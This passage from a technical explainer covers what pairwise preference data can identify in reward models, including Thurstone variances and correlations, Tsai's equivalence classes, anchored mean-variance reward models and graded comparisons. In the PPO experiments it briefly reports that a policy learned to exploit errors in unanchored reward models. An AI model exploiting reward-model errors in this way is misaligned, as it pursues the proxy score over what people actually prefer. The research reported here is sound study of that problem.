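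Older studies had a similar problem. Cattelan gives the example of two experiments in which people compare beverages. Analysts can relate the drinks in one experiment to those in the other only if at least one drink appears in both. Each prompt is like a separate experiment, with its own responses in place of drinks.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* reaches the same conclusion for a simpler model, in which all responses to a prompt share one noise level. Multiplying a prompt's rewards and noise level by the same factor changes no prediction. The paper proves that the noise level becomes identifiable if the model adds fixed offsets, in the reward's units, to the reward gaps, and if the compared responses form a loop (such as A with B, B with C and A with C) around which the offsets don't cancel. The offsets set the scale, but the developer has to choose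 them.

With only one pair of answers per prompt, comparisons cannot determine even the ratio between the two standard deviations. Any two positive standard deviations can fit the 60:40 vote on the necklace answers if the gap between the means is adjusted to match.

To identify variance ratios among n responses to a prompt, a developer would need preference proportions for at least 2n − 2 pairs. For five responses, that is eight of the ten possible pairs. Several evaluators would have to judge each pair, since one vote is a poor estimate of a proportion.

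### What pairwise data do recover

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyzes comparison records without assuming that responses have latent values. Each record contains a prompt, a winner and a loser. The only information about preferences in these records is the probability, for each prompt and each pair that people compare, that one response beats the other. If A wins 54 of every 100 comparisons with B, that probability is 0.54. Two reward models that agree on all these probabilities describe the data equally well, even if their means and variances differ.

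Pukdee and colleagues also prove when a Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the probabilities exactly. One sufficient condition is that, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently. A developer can arrange this by taking all the winners from a "good" generator and all the losers from a "bad" one. A response's score is then the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of appearing as a winner and its probability of appearing as a loser. A good Bradley-Terry fit to such data results from how the developer built the pairs, so it is not evidence that people disagree equally about all the responses.

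When no Bradley-Terry model fits, training finds the one whose probabilities are closest to the true ones on average, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. How often each pair is compared can therefore change the ranking, even if the items and the evaluators' opinions stay the same. In the earlier example, Bradley-Terry ranked B above A when all pairs were compared equally often. If people compare A with B three times as often as the other pairs, the fitted model ranks A above B.

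Pukdee and colleagues identify two properties that determine how much data a Bradley-Terry model needs. The first is the margin, the gap between two responses' true scores. A small error can reverse the order of two responses only if their scores are close. The second is connectivity, which measures how well the compared pairs constrain the differences between all the responses. For a simple list of items, connectivity is zero if the items split into two groups with no comparisons between them. The paper's upper bound on the error is inversely proportional to connectivity.

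They tested both ideas on artificial data with 16 items whose true scores they knew. Spacing the scores evenly, without changing their order, made the learned ranking more accurate, especially with few comparisons. They then varied how often high-scoring responses appeared as losers. Connectivity fell when this happened very often or very rarely. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. Choosing the losers to maximise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

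These results apply to models with a single score per response, and estimating variances as well requires more comparisons. Comparing A with B, B with C, C with D and D with E connects five responses, and the four resulting proportions determine the four score gaps in a Bradley-Terry model. Case III has eight unknowns for the same five responses, too many for four proportions to determine. The chain also has no loop, so only one route connects any two responses and we can't test whether the gaps are additive.

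### What the network adds

A mean-variance reward model still outputs a definite variance for every response, even if its training data contain only one pair per prompt. The network's shared weights constrain that variance. In the design used by Fang and colleagues, one set of weights converts the network's list of numbers for any prompt and response into a variance. Two responses with similar lists must therefore receive similar variances, even if they answer different prompts, so b(x) and c(x) can't vary freely from one prompt to the next.

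For example, suppose a network can detect only which of five length categories an answer belongs to. It then assigns the same mean and variance to every answer in a category, whatever the prompt. Single comparisons from thousands of prompts become repeated comparisons among five items. These give ten proportions for eight unknowns, so the variances may be identified. But this relies on the assumption that answers in the same category are interchangeable, which people's choices have not established.

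Real networks detect much more than length, including what the prompt asks. This makes the assumption less crude but also weakens the constraint, because a network that can distinguish prompts can come closer to giving each prompt its own scale. Training also changes the lists of numbers. When several solutions fit equally well, the architecture, starting weights and training procedure determine which one results. Fang and colleagues respond by adding judgments of single responses against fixed thresholds.

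A false assumption can make a model assign some answers a higher variance even when evaluators disagree no more about them than about others. Suppose that within every prompt, evaluators' opinions of each answer have a variance of 1, whatever its length. Long answers suit some prompts better than others, so their mean varies from prompt to prompt with a variance of 3. The network that detects only length cannot represent this variation as a difference in means. With one pair per prompt, the best fit therefore gives long answers a variance of 1 + 3 = 4, and all other answers a variance of 1. A developer might wrongly conclude from the 4 that long answers divide evaluators more than short ones do.

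## Can unequal variance be told apart from correlation?

Case III assumes that latent values are independent, which is hard to believe for responses to the same prompt. An evaluator who dislikes one refusal will probably dislike another, so the latent values of the two refusals are correlated across evaluators. Once a model allows such correlations, we can no longer tell from comparisons which items have large variances.

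### One set of choices, two descriptions

Let σii be the variance of item i and σij the covariance between items i and j. In this notation, Thurstone's variance for the difference between two latent values is:

σii + σjj − 2σij

We can assign each item i a number di, which may be negative, and add di + dj to entry (i, j) of the covariance matrix. This changes the variance of item i by 2di, the variance of item j by 2dj, and their covariance by di + dj. The variance of the difference between the two items therefore changes by 2di + 2dj − 2(di + dj) = 0. The covariance between any two differences also stays the same, because the added terms cancel. If latent values are jointly normal, the probability of every comparison and ranking depends only on the gaps between means and on the variances and covariances of the differences, so these probabilities don't change either.

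In this example, d is 0.25, 0 and −0.25 for items 1, 2 and 3:

| | Independent items | Items with equal variances |
|---|---|---|
| Variances of items 1, 2, 3 | 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Covariances of 1 with 2, 1 with 3, 2 with 3 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.25, 0, −0.25 |
| Variances of the differences, in the same order | 1.5, 2, 2.5 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |

In the first description, people disagree most about item 3. In the second, they disagree equally about all three items, but their judgements of item 3 are the least correlated with their judgements of the others. Comparisons and rankings cannot distinguish between the two descriptions.

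The numbers di come from a random amount shared by all items. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* notes that adding such an amount to every item's latent value changes no choice. An evaluator in a generous mood may value every response more highly but will still prefer the same one. The shared amount adds its own variance, plus its covariances with items i and j, to entry (i, j) of the matrix, and this total has the form di + dj.

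The earlier finding that item A varies far more than B or C depended entirely on assuming independence, and without that assumption it can be reversed. A had a variance of 4, and B and C each had a variance of 0.25. Setting d to −1.875 for A and 1.875 for B and C gives A a variance of 0.25, and gives B and C variances of 4 with a covariance of 3.75. Suppose A is a helpful answer and B and C are two refusals. In the first description, people disagree about the helpful answer. In the second, they largely agree about it and disagree about the refusals, but people who like one refusal tend to like the other.

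An equal-variance description always exists. It gives every item the same variance v and sets the covariance of each pair to v minus half the variance of their difference. The resulting covariance matrix is valid whenever v is large enough. For A, B and C, v = 4 works, with a correlation of 0.94 between B and C and 0.47 between A and each of them.

A mean-variance reward model trained with the Case III loss avoids the ambiguity between unequal variance and correlation only by assuming independence. If that assumption is false, the model may assign a high variance to the one response that everyone judges the same way.

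### Tsai's equivalence classes

In 2000, Tsai addressed this problem for rankings by sorting covariance matrices into equivalence classes. All matrices in a class predict the same rankings, so data can at best identify the class. The paper completely characterises the classes that contain Case V and Case III.

The Case V class includes matrices with unequal variances. For example, variances of 1, 1.5 and 2 with covariances of 0.25 (items 1 and 2), 0.5 (1 and 3) and 0.75 (2 and 3) give every difference a variance of 2, just as three independent items with variances of 1 would. A good Case V fit is therefore evidence that the differences have equal variances, but not that the items do.

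*Remarks on the Identifiability of Thurstonian Paired Comparison Models Under Multiple Judgment* (Tsai, 2003) extends the analysis to studies in which each evaluator judges every pair. Multiplying the whole covariance matrix by a positive number c, then adding di + dj to each entry (i, j), gives a matrix that fits equally well once the means are rescaled to match, provided it is still a valid covariance matrix.

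Data can still sometimes show that items are correlated. Add a second helpful answer, D, to the second description above, independent of the other answers and with a variance of 0.25. If all four items were independent, these two sums would be equal, because each would be the total of the four variances:

- The variance of A − D plus the variance of B − C.
- The variance of A − B plus the variance of C − D.

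Here the first sum is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 and the second is 4.25 + 4.25 = 8.5. The d terms do not affect the variances of differences, so no choice of d can make the four items independent. Maydeu-Olivares and Böckenholt analysed real data on car preferences in which independence failed and a model with correlations fitted.

Even then, we could not tell from the data which kind of answer divides people. Setting d to −1.875 for the refusals and 1.875 for the helpful answers moves all the disagreement from the refusals to the helpful answers. We can conclude only that people disagree about refusing relative to helping. Equal variances always remain possible, even when the data rule out independence.

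### Setting every variance to one

Psychologists call a Thurstone model with no restrictions on its covariances the unrestricted model. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández (2007), in *Identification and Small Sample Estimation of Thurstone’s Unrestricted Model for Paired Comparisons*, impose n + 2 constraints to obtain a unique solution for n items, where n is at least three. One constraint fixes the zero of the means, n remove the freedom to choose a d for each item, and the last fixes the unit.

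An earlier version set the last item's covariances to zero and the variances of the first and last items to one, so the other variances and covariances had to be interpreted relative to those values. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández instead set all n variances to one, so that the matrix contains correlations, and require the first item's correlations with the others to add up to one. The requirement on the sum is as arbitrary as the one on the variances, since replacing every correlation ρ with cρ + 1 − c gives an equally good solution if the result is still a valid correlation matrix and the means and any error variances are rescaled to match.

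In the three-item example, the correlations were 0.25, 0 and −0.25. With c = 0.5 they become 0.625, 0.5 and 0.375, so even the sign of a correlation can depend on the convention.

Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández apply the method to the choices of 96 female students, who saw every pair among three former First Ladies and three athletes and chose whom they would rather talk to for an hour. In the first solution, the correlation between preferences for Nancy Reagan and Hillary Clinton was −0.37. The researchers expected a stronger negative relationship, so they raised c to 1.10, the largest value the data allowed, which made the correlation −0.51. A c of 0.5 would have made it about +0.3 and fit the data equally well.

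The choice also affected which results were statistically significant. In the first solution, preferences for the speed skater Bonnie Blair correlated significantly with preferences for everyone except Clinton. After the change, none of those correlations was significant. Neither solution can show whether Clinton divided opinion more than Blair, because both set the two variances to one.

### Evaluators who contradict themselves

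If one person judges every pair and their latent values stay fixed throughout the session, Thurstone's model predicts that their answers will form a ranking. Under the model, someone who prefers A to B and B to C can't also prefer C to A, but real people often do.

Seven items form 21 pairs, which allow 2,097,152 patterns of answers. Only 5,040 of them are transitive, meaning consistent with a ranking. Maydeu-Olivares points out in *Thurstonian covariance and correlation structures for multiple judgment paired comparison data* that Thurstone's model gives every intransitive pattern a probability of zero, so a single evaluator whose answers are intransitive refutes it.

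In 1987 Yoshio Takane solved this by adding a separate error to each comparison. The evaluator prefers A to B when

XA − XB + eAB > 0

where XA and XB are the latent values and eAB is a normal error that belongs to that pair alone. Someone whose latent values put A above B and B above C may still choose C over A if the error for that pair is large enough. Every pattern then has a positive probability.

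These errors are needed to account for circular choices only when latent values persist from one comparison to the next. Circular choices can occur without them if each comparison comes from a different person or if latent values are drawn afresh each time. With one judgment per evaluator, the error variance also cannot be separated from the variance of the difference between latent values.

Estimating a separate error variance for every pair requires much more data. In simulations with seven items, Maydeu-Olivares found that 100 evaluators were enough for accurate estimates if all 21 pairs shared one error variance. When each pair had its own, the average estimates of those variances were 6% to 28% too high with 500 evaluators, and up to 11% too high with 1,000. In the celebrity study, allowing separate error variances produced two negative estimates. A variance can't be negative, so Maydeu-Olivares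 and Hernández used a shared error variance.

### What a third option reveals

Reward-model datasets usually contain isolated pairs, which can't narrow the model down even to Tsai's equivalence class. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* proves this for the correlated probit model, the economists' name for jointly normal latent values with any means and covariances. The paper removes the known ambiguities by requiring the means and each row of the covariance matrix to sum to zero, and the variances to sum to the number of items. Even so, for three or more items, infinitely many sets of means and covariances predict exactly the same pairwise choices.

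The simplest case is again equal means, where every pair splits evenly. When the means all differ, the proof shifts them slightly and adjusts the variance of each difference to compensate. In the A, B, C example, with B's mean fixed at 1 and C's at 0, A's mean could be anywhere from 1.12 to 1.28 without changing any pairwise proportion.

Asking people for the best of three items adds information. Suppose items 1, 2 and 3 from the table have equal means. Every pair splits 50:50, but item 1 is the favourite of 29.7% of people, item 2 of 33.6% and item 3 of 36.7%. If all the differences had the same variance, each item would be the favourite of one third of people. Item 3 is also the most frequent last choice. Both descriptions in the table predict these same percentages, so the pattern is not clear evidence that item 3 is divisive.

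The paper's proof that such data are sufficient begins with three items and uses the probabilities of complete rankings, which can be calculated from pairwise and best-of-three choice probabilities together. For example, the probability of the ranking i, j, k is the probability that j beats k minus the probability that j is the best of the three. Best-of-three choices alone would not be enough for three items, because they give two independent proportions for four unknowns.

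The argument then has three steps:

1. Each pairwise proportion gives a z-value, as in Thurstone's model.
2. With the z-values fixed, the share of people who prefer one item to both of the others rises steadily with the correlation between the two differences. That share therefore determines the correlation.
3. The standard deviations of the three differences behave like the sides of a triangle, and the correlations determine its angles. Angles fix a triangle's shape but not its size, so the only thing left undetermined is the unit.

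With more than three items, triangles that share a side can be put on a common scale and joined. This determines the variances of all the differences, and therefore the gaps between means.

The paper also gives an algorithm that estimates every mean and covariance for n items to within ε. The number of rankings it needs grows at most as n²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. Halving the error or doubling the number of items therefore takes about four times as many rankings. A matching lower bound shows that no method with a fixed choice of trios can do much better, because each pair has to appear in about 1/ε² rankings.

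The guarantee is much weaker when some rankings are rare. If γ is the probability of the least likely ranking of any three items, the bound also grows as 1/γ²⁴, so halving γ multiplies the bound by about 17 million. The true requirement may be far lower than this upper bound, but the bound is of little use for prompts with one obviously bad response, which will rarely be ranked first.

### Which result came first?

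*Learning Correlated Reward Models* presents its identifiability guarantees as the first for these models, stating that previously "even identifiability results, disregarding any statistical considerations, did not exist". That claim is too strong. The paper cites earlier work by economists on removing the model's symmetries, but neither of Tsai's papers.

Tsai's 2000 paper establishes when two covariance structures predict the same rankings, and the 2003 paper does the same for evaluators who judge every pair. Maydeu-Olivares and Hernández used the 2003 rule to generate every solution equivalent to a fitted one. Researchers therefore already knew what such data can and cannot identify.

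The newer paper proves that rankings of three items are sufficient, even if different people rank each trio. This does not follow from a result about complete rankings, because complete rankings contain more information. A ranking of ten items includes a ranking of every trio, but separate rankings of trios don't show how any one person would rank all ten. The paper also contributes the impossibility proof for isolated pairs, the algorithm and the sample bounds.

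### Does it improve predictions?

The paper's experiments test whether correlations help predict a person's choices. A model sees how someone ranks four items and predicts which of two others that person prefers. These are the median accuracies on artificial data in which the true covariances are known:

| Means | Latent values | Logit | Correlated model, from pairs | Correlated model, from best-of-three |
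|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | Independent, unequal variances | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| All equal | Random covariances | 50% | 51% | 67% |
| Random | Random covariances | 63% | 68% | 71% |

The logit model extends Bradley-Terry to choices among several items. In the second row, pairs contain no information about the covariances, and only best-of-three data help estimate them. When the true latent values were independent, the model trained on pairs still estimated nonzero correlations between them.

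The first row also illustrates the equivalence, since its independent items can be described as having equal variances and non-zero correlations. Those correlations are useless for this task, because how someone ranks four of the items gives no information about how they rank the other two.

The gains on real preferences for sushi, jokes and films were smaller. Best-of-three training beat pairwise training by one to five percentage points. Its results ranged from one point worse to two points better than those of the logit model, which has no correlations. On the sushi dataset in which everyone ranked the same ten kinds, median accuracy was 66% for the logit model, 65% for pairwise training and 68% for best-of-three.

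Correlations mattered more for choosing a menu of two kinds of sushi. The logit model's menu had two cuts of tuna, which largely appeal to the same people. The menu from the model trained on best-of-three choices had tuna and sea urchin, and it included the favourite of more people in the test data. A developer who wants to show users two different responses faces a similar problem.

### Hidden groups of evaluators

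Normal distributions poorly describe evaluators who fall into a few opposing camps. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, instead assume that each response has known features, such as its length, and that each evaluator has a personal weight for every feature. They aim to learn how these weights are distributed across the population.

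Suppose half the evaluators like length and the other half dislike it equally. Every pair then splits 50:50, as if nobody cared about length. Chidambaram and colleagues use such opposing groups to prove that one pairwise choice per evaluator cannot identify the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many evaluators.

A choice among three responses can distinguish the two situations. If a long response scores 1 for length, a medium one 0 and a short one −1, and the weight on length is +2 for half the evaluators and −2 for the rest, the logit model predicts that 44% choose the long response, 12% the medium one and 44% the short one. If nobody cared about length, each would get a third. Chidambaram and colleagues use an earlier econometrics theorem to show that, under mild conditions, one such choice from each of infinitely many evaluators identifies the whole distribution of weights.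 The theorem requires the features of the available responses to vary enough, and the model assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of those features.

Records of who made each judgment can also help. If an evaluator judges several pairs, a developer can see which preferences go together. Chidambaram and colleagues' algorithm uses such records to estimate each evaluator's group, and trains a separate language model for each group. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that anonymous data can be inadequate even for a single shared model, because they cannot be used to determine the average reward across different types of user. In a 60:40 vote, for example, the majority's preference might be mild and the minority's strong, so the losing response could have the higher average reward.

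### What remains a convention

With rankings, or with several judgments from each evaluator, a developer can estimate how strongly people differ about one response relative to another, up to the choice of unit. This is enough for decisions such as choosing the sushi menu. A random amount shared by all the items raises the expected value of every menu equally, so the best menu is the same under every equivalent description.

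Giving a response its own variance is not enough to tell unequal variance from correlation. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* calls sea urchin "very divisive", but it requires each row of the covariance matrix to sum to zero, so its variances measure disagreement relative to the average of the ten kinds of sushi on the menu. Sea urchin might not appear as divisive if the menu were different.

Suppose evaluators differ only in how much they like refusals, and this liking has a variance of 1. If seven of eight responses are refusals, the paper's convention, before the final choice of unit, gives the one helpful answer a variance of 0.77 and each refusal a variance of 0.02. If seven of the eight are helpful, the refusal gets 0.77 and each helpful answer 0.02. The response of the rarer type appears divisive in each case, even though the evaluators' opinions are the same in both.

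The problem remains even when the features are known. In the length example, the weight on length is +2 or −2, so the rewards of the long, medium and short responses have variances of 4, 0 and 4 across evaluators. If the developer scores length as 2, 1 and 0 instead, every choice probability stays the same, but the variances become 16, 4 and 0. People now appear to agree completely about the short response, although half of them like it best. To check whether they agree, the developer would have to ask about that response on its own, against a standard that does not shift with the evaluator's mood.

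## Which extra judgments make the variances measurable?

Suppose evaluators see one response at a time and answer two questions: "Is this acceptable?" and "Is this excellent?" Each question sets a threshold on the scale, and a response passes when its latent value is above the threshold. The two pass rates are enough to calculate the response's mean and standard deviation.

### From pass rates to a mean and a spread

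Call the thresholds τ1 and τ2, with τ1 the lower, and convert the two pass rates into z-values z1 and z2. If latent values are normal, z1 = (μ − τ1) / σ and z2 = (μ − τ2) / σ. Subtracting one equation from the other removes the mean, which gives:

σ = (τ2 − τ1) / (z1 − z2)

μ = τ1 + σ × z1

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and 84% of evaluators pass a response at the lower threshold and 16% at the upper. The z-values are then 1 and −1, and the standard deviation is the gap between the thresholds divided by the gap between the z-values, or 2 / 2 = 1. A second response with pass rates of 69% and 31% has z-values of 0.5 and −0.5, so its standard deviation is 2 / 1 = 2. Both means are 0, so evaluators comparing the two responses directly would split evenly, whatever the standard deviations.

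One threshold is not enough to measure the variance, because a pass rate of 84% at a threshold of −1 fits both a mean of 0 with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 2.

The position of the thresholds affects precision. If the true standard deviation is 1, its estimate from 100 evaluators has a standard error of about 0.10 with thresholds at −1 and 1. Moving the thresholds to −0.1 and 0.1 raises the standard error to 0.34, because almost everyone who passes the response at one threshold also passes it at the other. Very distant thresholds also reduce precision, because nearly all evaluators then give the same answers.

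Psychologists used sorting tasks of this kind long before reward models existed. Thurstone's *Fechner's Law and the Method of Equal-Appearing Intervals* describes an experiment in which people sort weighted envelopes into five piles that seem equally spaced in weight. Thurstone ran his own sorting experiment mainly to show the limitations of this method. His method of successive categories also uses sorting, but it estimates the boundaries between the piles from the data, so the piles need not be equally spaced.

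Two thresholds set the zero and the unit, and the formulas above give each response's mean and standard deviation. Each response's pass rate at any further threshold then gives a separate estimate of where that threshold lies. Suppose the two responses above have pass rates of 2.3% and 16% at a third threshold. The first rate puts the threshold 2 standard deviations above the mean, at 2 × 1 = 2. The second puts it 1 standard deviation above the mean, also at 1 × 2 = 2. A disagreement larger than sampling error would mean that either the latent values are not normal or people use different thresholds for the two responses. Two thresholds alone don't allow this check, because each response then has only two pass rates, and both are needed to estimate its mean and standard deviation.

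In *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model*, Kornbrot (1978) tested a logistic version of the theory with eight sounds and eight loudness categories. She found no significant departures from it, even when payoffs biased the answers. Only two students took part, so the result provides little evidence about whether a large group of evaluators would share the same category boundaries.

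In his law of categorical judgment, the psychometrician Warren Torgerson let boundaries fluctuate from one judgment to the next, just as items do. If the item and boundary are independent, the z-value is (μ − τ) / √(σ² + σb²), where σb² is the variance of the boundary. This is Thurstone's law of comparative judgment with a boundary in place of the second item. An analyst who treats moving boundaries as fixed overestimates every item variance by σb². With a boundary variance of 4, items with variances of 1 and 4 appear to have variances of 5 and 8, and the ratio of their standard deviations falls from 2 to 1.26.

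### What thresholds add to comparisons

Böckenholt (2004) points out in *Comparative judgments as an alternative to ratings* that comparisons cannot show whether either item is attractive. Someone who prefers one refusal to another may consider both unacceptable. He presents three methods that may locate the missing zero point by comparing nested models, where one model is a special case of the other.

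For reward models, a threshold shared by all prompts sets a common zero point, so a different constant b(x) can no longer be added to each prompt's means. Each prompt's means and standard deviations can still be multiplied by a factor c(x), because this changes no pass rate when the means are measured from the threshold. A second shared threshold rules out this rescaling by making the distance from "acceptable" to "excellent" a common unit. A developer can then compare variances across prompts, for example to test whether people disagree more about love poems than about capital cities.

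Thresholds can also resolve the earlier ambiguity in the example of the helpful answer and the two refusals. The helpful answer had a mean of 1.2, but comparisons could not determine whether its standard deviation was 2 or 0.5. With thresholds at 0 and 2, a standard deviation of 2 gives pass rates of 73% and 34%, while a standard deviation of 0.5 gives 99% and 5%. This works only if the thresholds are fixed. If an evaluator's thresholds shift by the same amount as all the responses, the ambiguity returns.

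Cheng, Yang and Hsu (2025), in *Identifiability of Polychoric Models with Latent Elliptical Distributions*, prove a more general result for ratings of several items on a scale with at least three points. Setting the lowest cut-off to 0 and the highest to 1 for every item identifies all the means, variances and covariances. The proof covers normal latent values and several related distributions. The paper also shows that these constraints do not reduce the range of data the model can fit, so one cannot tell from the ratings alone whether the outer cut-offs differ from item to item.

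### Anchors for a reward model

Fang and colleagues apply the two-threshold formulas to every prompt and response. Their Proposition 2 states that the two pass rates, as functions of the prompt and response, uniquely determine the mean and standard deviation. They call the thresholds anchors, and each anchored response in the training data is labeled as below both, between them or above both.

The model's probabilities for these labels are 1 − q1, q1 − q2 and q2, where q1 and q2 are its predicted pass rates. The anchor loss is the negative log probability of the observed label. Training minimises the comparison loss plus λ times the anchor loss, with λ set to 0.1 in the main experiments.

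Suppose the thresholds are at −1 and 1 and the predicted mean is 0. If the predicted standard deviation rises from 1 to 2, the log loss on a label above both thresholds falls from 1.84 to 1.18, while the loss on a label between them rises from 0.38 to 0.96. Training on extreme labels therefore raises the predicted standard deviation, and training on middle labels lowers it.

The paper also proves that the estimates converge to the true functions as the amount of data grows. The error shrinks in proportion to n^(−α/(2α + d)), where n is the size of the smaller of the two datasets, d is the number of features and α measures how smooth the true functions are. With α = 2 and ten features, halving the error takes 128 times as much data. With the 4,096 features of a LLaMA 7B network, it would take 2^2050 times as much. The theorem also assumes fixed features, although training changes them, so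 it is not a practical guide to the accuracy of a real reward model.

In the simulation, the researchers knew the true mean and standard deviation of every response. They generated 10,000 training examples and made each anchor label by drawing a latent value from the response's true distribution and comparing it with the thresholds. Over 20 runs, the anchored model recovered the mean and standard deviation functions better than a mean-variance model trained only on comparisons. It was still clearly better when 40% of the anchor labels were wrong. This shows the method works when the anchor labels come from the same distribution as the preferences.

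The main experiments used four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The votes in PersonalLLM come from ten reward models, so they contain no human disagreement. In all four datasets, Fang and colleagues discarded pairs with an even split, which removed some of the most disputed comparisons.

They tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark that checks whether a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score. The anchor labels came from an existing reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, or from one of two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for Llama networks with 1, 3 or 8 billion parameters:

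| Training data and network | Bradley-Terry, soft labels | Bradley-Terry, majority votes | Mean-variance, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek Pro anchors | DeepSeek Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7 | 58.6 | 48.1 | 67.0 | 55.6 | 58.6 |
| MultiPref, 3B | 71.7 | 75.9 | 73.2 | 82.1 | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6 | 69.0 | 78.3 | 82.9 | 80.7 | 83.1 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2 | 73.5 | 68.7 | 74.9 | 73.5 | 72.7 |
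| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1 | 85.1 | 88.2 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| HelpSteer3, 3B | 79.4 | 77.7 | 78.7 | 82.7 | 79.9 | 83.8 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3 | 68.6 | 70.6 | 71.7 | 71.7 | 70.3 |

Anchors usually helped, most of all on MultiPref. On the 1B network, models trained with half the anchor labels beat nearly all the models without anchors. The gains were smaller on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The 8B network trained on HelpSteer2 scored 60.4% without anchors and 61.8% with DeepSeek Pro anchors. But for the 3B network on MultiPref, soft-label Bradley-Terry scored 59.3%, compared with 58.2% with DeepSeek Flash anchors.

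Fang and colleagues attribute the improvement to identifying the variance. But the anchor labels also add information from another model about which responses are good. Skywork itself scores 93.1% on RewardBench, above every model in the table. The experiments don't include an equal-variance model trained on the same anchor labels, which would separate the two explanations. Copying cannot fully explain the improvement, since DeepSeek Flash alone scores 81.7% and the 3B network trained on its labels and HelpSteer3 reached 83.8%. The comparisons also contributed, though not necessarily through the variance.

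The researchers then used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to select responses. A 1B Llama model generated 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and a larger reward model, UltraRM-13b, scored the responses that each 3B model selected. The anchored models selected higher-scoring responses than the others, and the one with Skywork anchors did best. Selection improved further when the models ranked responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution, such as the 16% quantile (the mean minus one standard deviation), instead of by its mean.

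They also trained the same Llama network against each reward model on 20,000 examples, using the policy optimisation algorithm PPO. Performance was stable with the anchored reward models but soon fell with the unanchored mean-variance model and with Bradley-Terry trained on majority votes, as the language model learned to exploit their errors. Fang and colleagues do not report a similarly rapid fall for Bradley-Terry trained on soft labels, so a learned variance may not be necessary to avoid it. Both experiments used UltraRM as the judge, so neither shows whether people would prefer the results.

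### Can these anchor labels carry human disagreement?

The two-threshold formula requires pass rates, which means several judgments of the same response that can differ. The paper's appendix describes a different procedure. Skywork gives each response a single score. The DeepSeek models rate it from 1 to 10 on six qualities, and a weighted sum combines the ratings into one score, with weights of 25% each for instruction following and factual correctness, 20% for completeness, and 10% each for clarity, conciseness and safety. The DeepSeek models run at temperature 0, which removes random variation from their answers. The thresholds are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores.

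Each response's label is therefore fixed. A response that half of all people loved and half hated would still get one score and one label, just like a response that everybody found mediocre, so the labels don't record human disagreement. If a response's fixed label lies between the thresholds, the response passes the lower one 100% of the time and the upper one 0% of the time, and the best-fitting standard deviation for that response alone is zero.

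In practice, the anchor loss does not drive every standard deviation to zero, because the network cannot predict the scores perfectly. Suppose a group of responses look identical to the network, and 16% of them have the lowest label, 68% the middle one and 16% the highest. With thresholds at −1 and 1, the network fits these labels best by giving each response a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. That standard deviation describes how the scorer's ratings vary across the group, and it could be 1 even if people agreed completely about every response.

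Human votes enter only through the comparisons, but the anchors can help interpret those votes. If the anchors fix the two means, the vote determines the standard deviation of the difference. For example, the 60:40 vote on the necklace answers has a z-value of 0.25. If the external scorer rates the long answer one unit higher, the standard deviation of the difference must be about 4, or 2.8 for each answer if the two are equal. In that case, the large-variance account of the vote is the right one.

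That conclusion holds only if the scorer's means match the evaluators'. If the scorer overrates long answers and the true gap is 0.36, the same vote implies a standard deviation of only 1 for each answer. The scorer's error would then appear in the reward model as human disagreement. The simulation could not reveal this problem because it drew its comparisons and anchor labels from the same distributions.

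Fang and colleagues mention human evaluators as a possible source of anchor labels. A developer would need to keep each person's answer separate, because averaging the answers into one score before applying the thresholds would remove the disagreement that the method is supposed to measure.

### Slightly better or much better

Graded comparisons are an easier source of extra information to get, since several preference datasets already contain them. An evaluator says whether A is slightly or much better than B. Cut points on the difference between latent values separate the answers, as in Zhang and colleagues' model, and act like the thresholds for single responses.

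The necklace vote again shows how this helps. Let "much better" mean a difference of more than 1.5:

| Account of the 60:40 vote | Gap between means | Standard deviation of the difference | Long answer much better | Short answer much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small difference in means | 0.36 | 1.41 | 21% | 9% |
| A large variance | 1 | 3.96 | 45% | 26% |

Under the first account only 30% of evaluators have a strong preference in either direction, and under the second 71% do.

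The value 1.5 only sets the unit. If the cut points are the same for all prompts, graded comparisons identify the mean and standard deviation of every difference up to one overall scale. Cheng and colleagues prove the corresponding result for comparisons with more than two possible answers by placing the outermost cut points at −1 and 1. They therefore recommend offering more than two answers.

Graded comparisons of one pair still do not show which response people disagree about. In the large-variance account, the variance of the difference is about 15.7. Each response could contribute 7.85, or one could contribute 15 and the other 0.7.

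A third response resolves this if latent values are independent. Write vAB for the variance of the difference between A and B. Then:

σA² = (vAB + vAC − vBC) / 2

For the earlier items A, B and C, the variances of the differences A − B, A − C and B − C are 4.25, 4.25 and 0.5, so A's variance is (4.25 + 4.25 − 0.5) / 2 = 4. Unlike ordinary comparisons, this method works even if all three means are equal, but it does not solve the problem of correlation.

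A recent reward model learns the cut points but does not estimate the spread. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, were dissatisfied with methods that insert preference strength by hand. The developers of Llama 2, for instance, tried required reward margins of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for four levels of preference. Afsharrad and colleagues use ordinal regression instead:

P(answer at or below level k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ζk − (rA − rB)))

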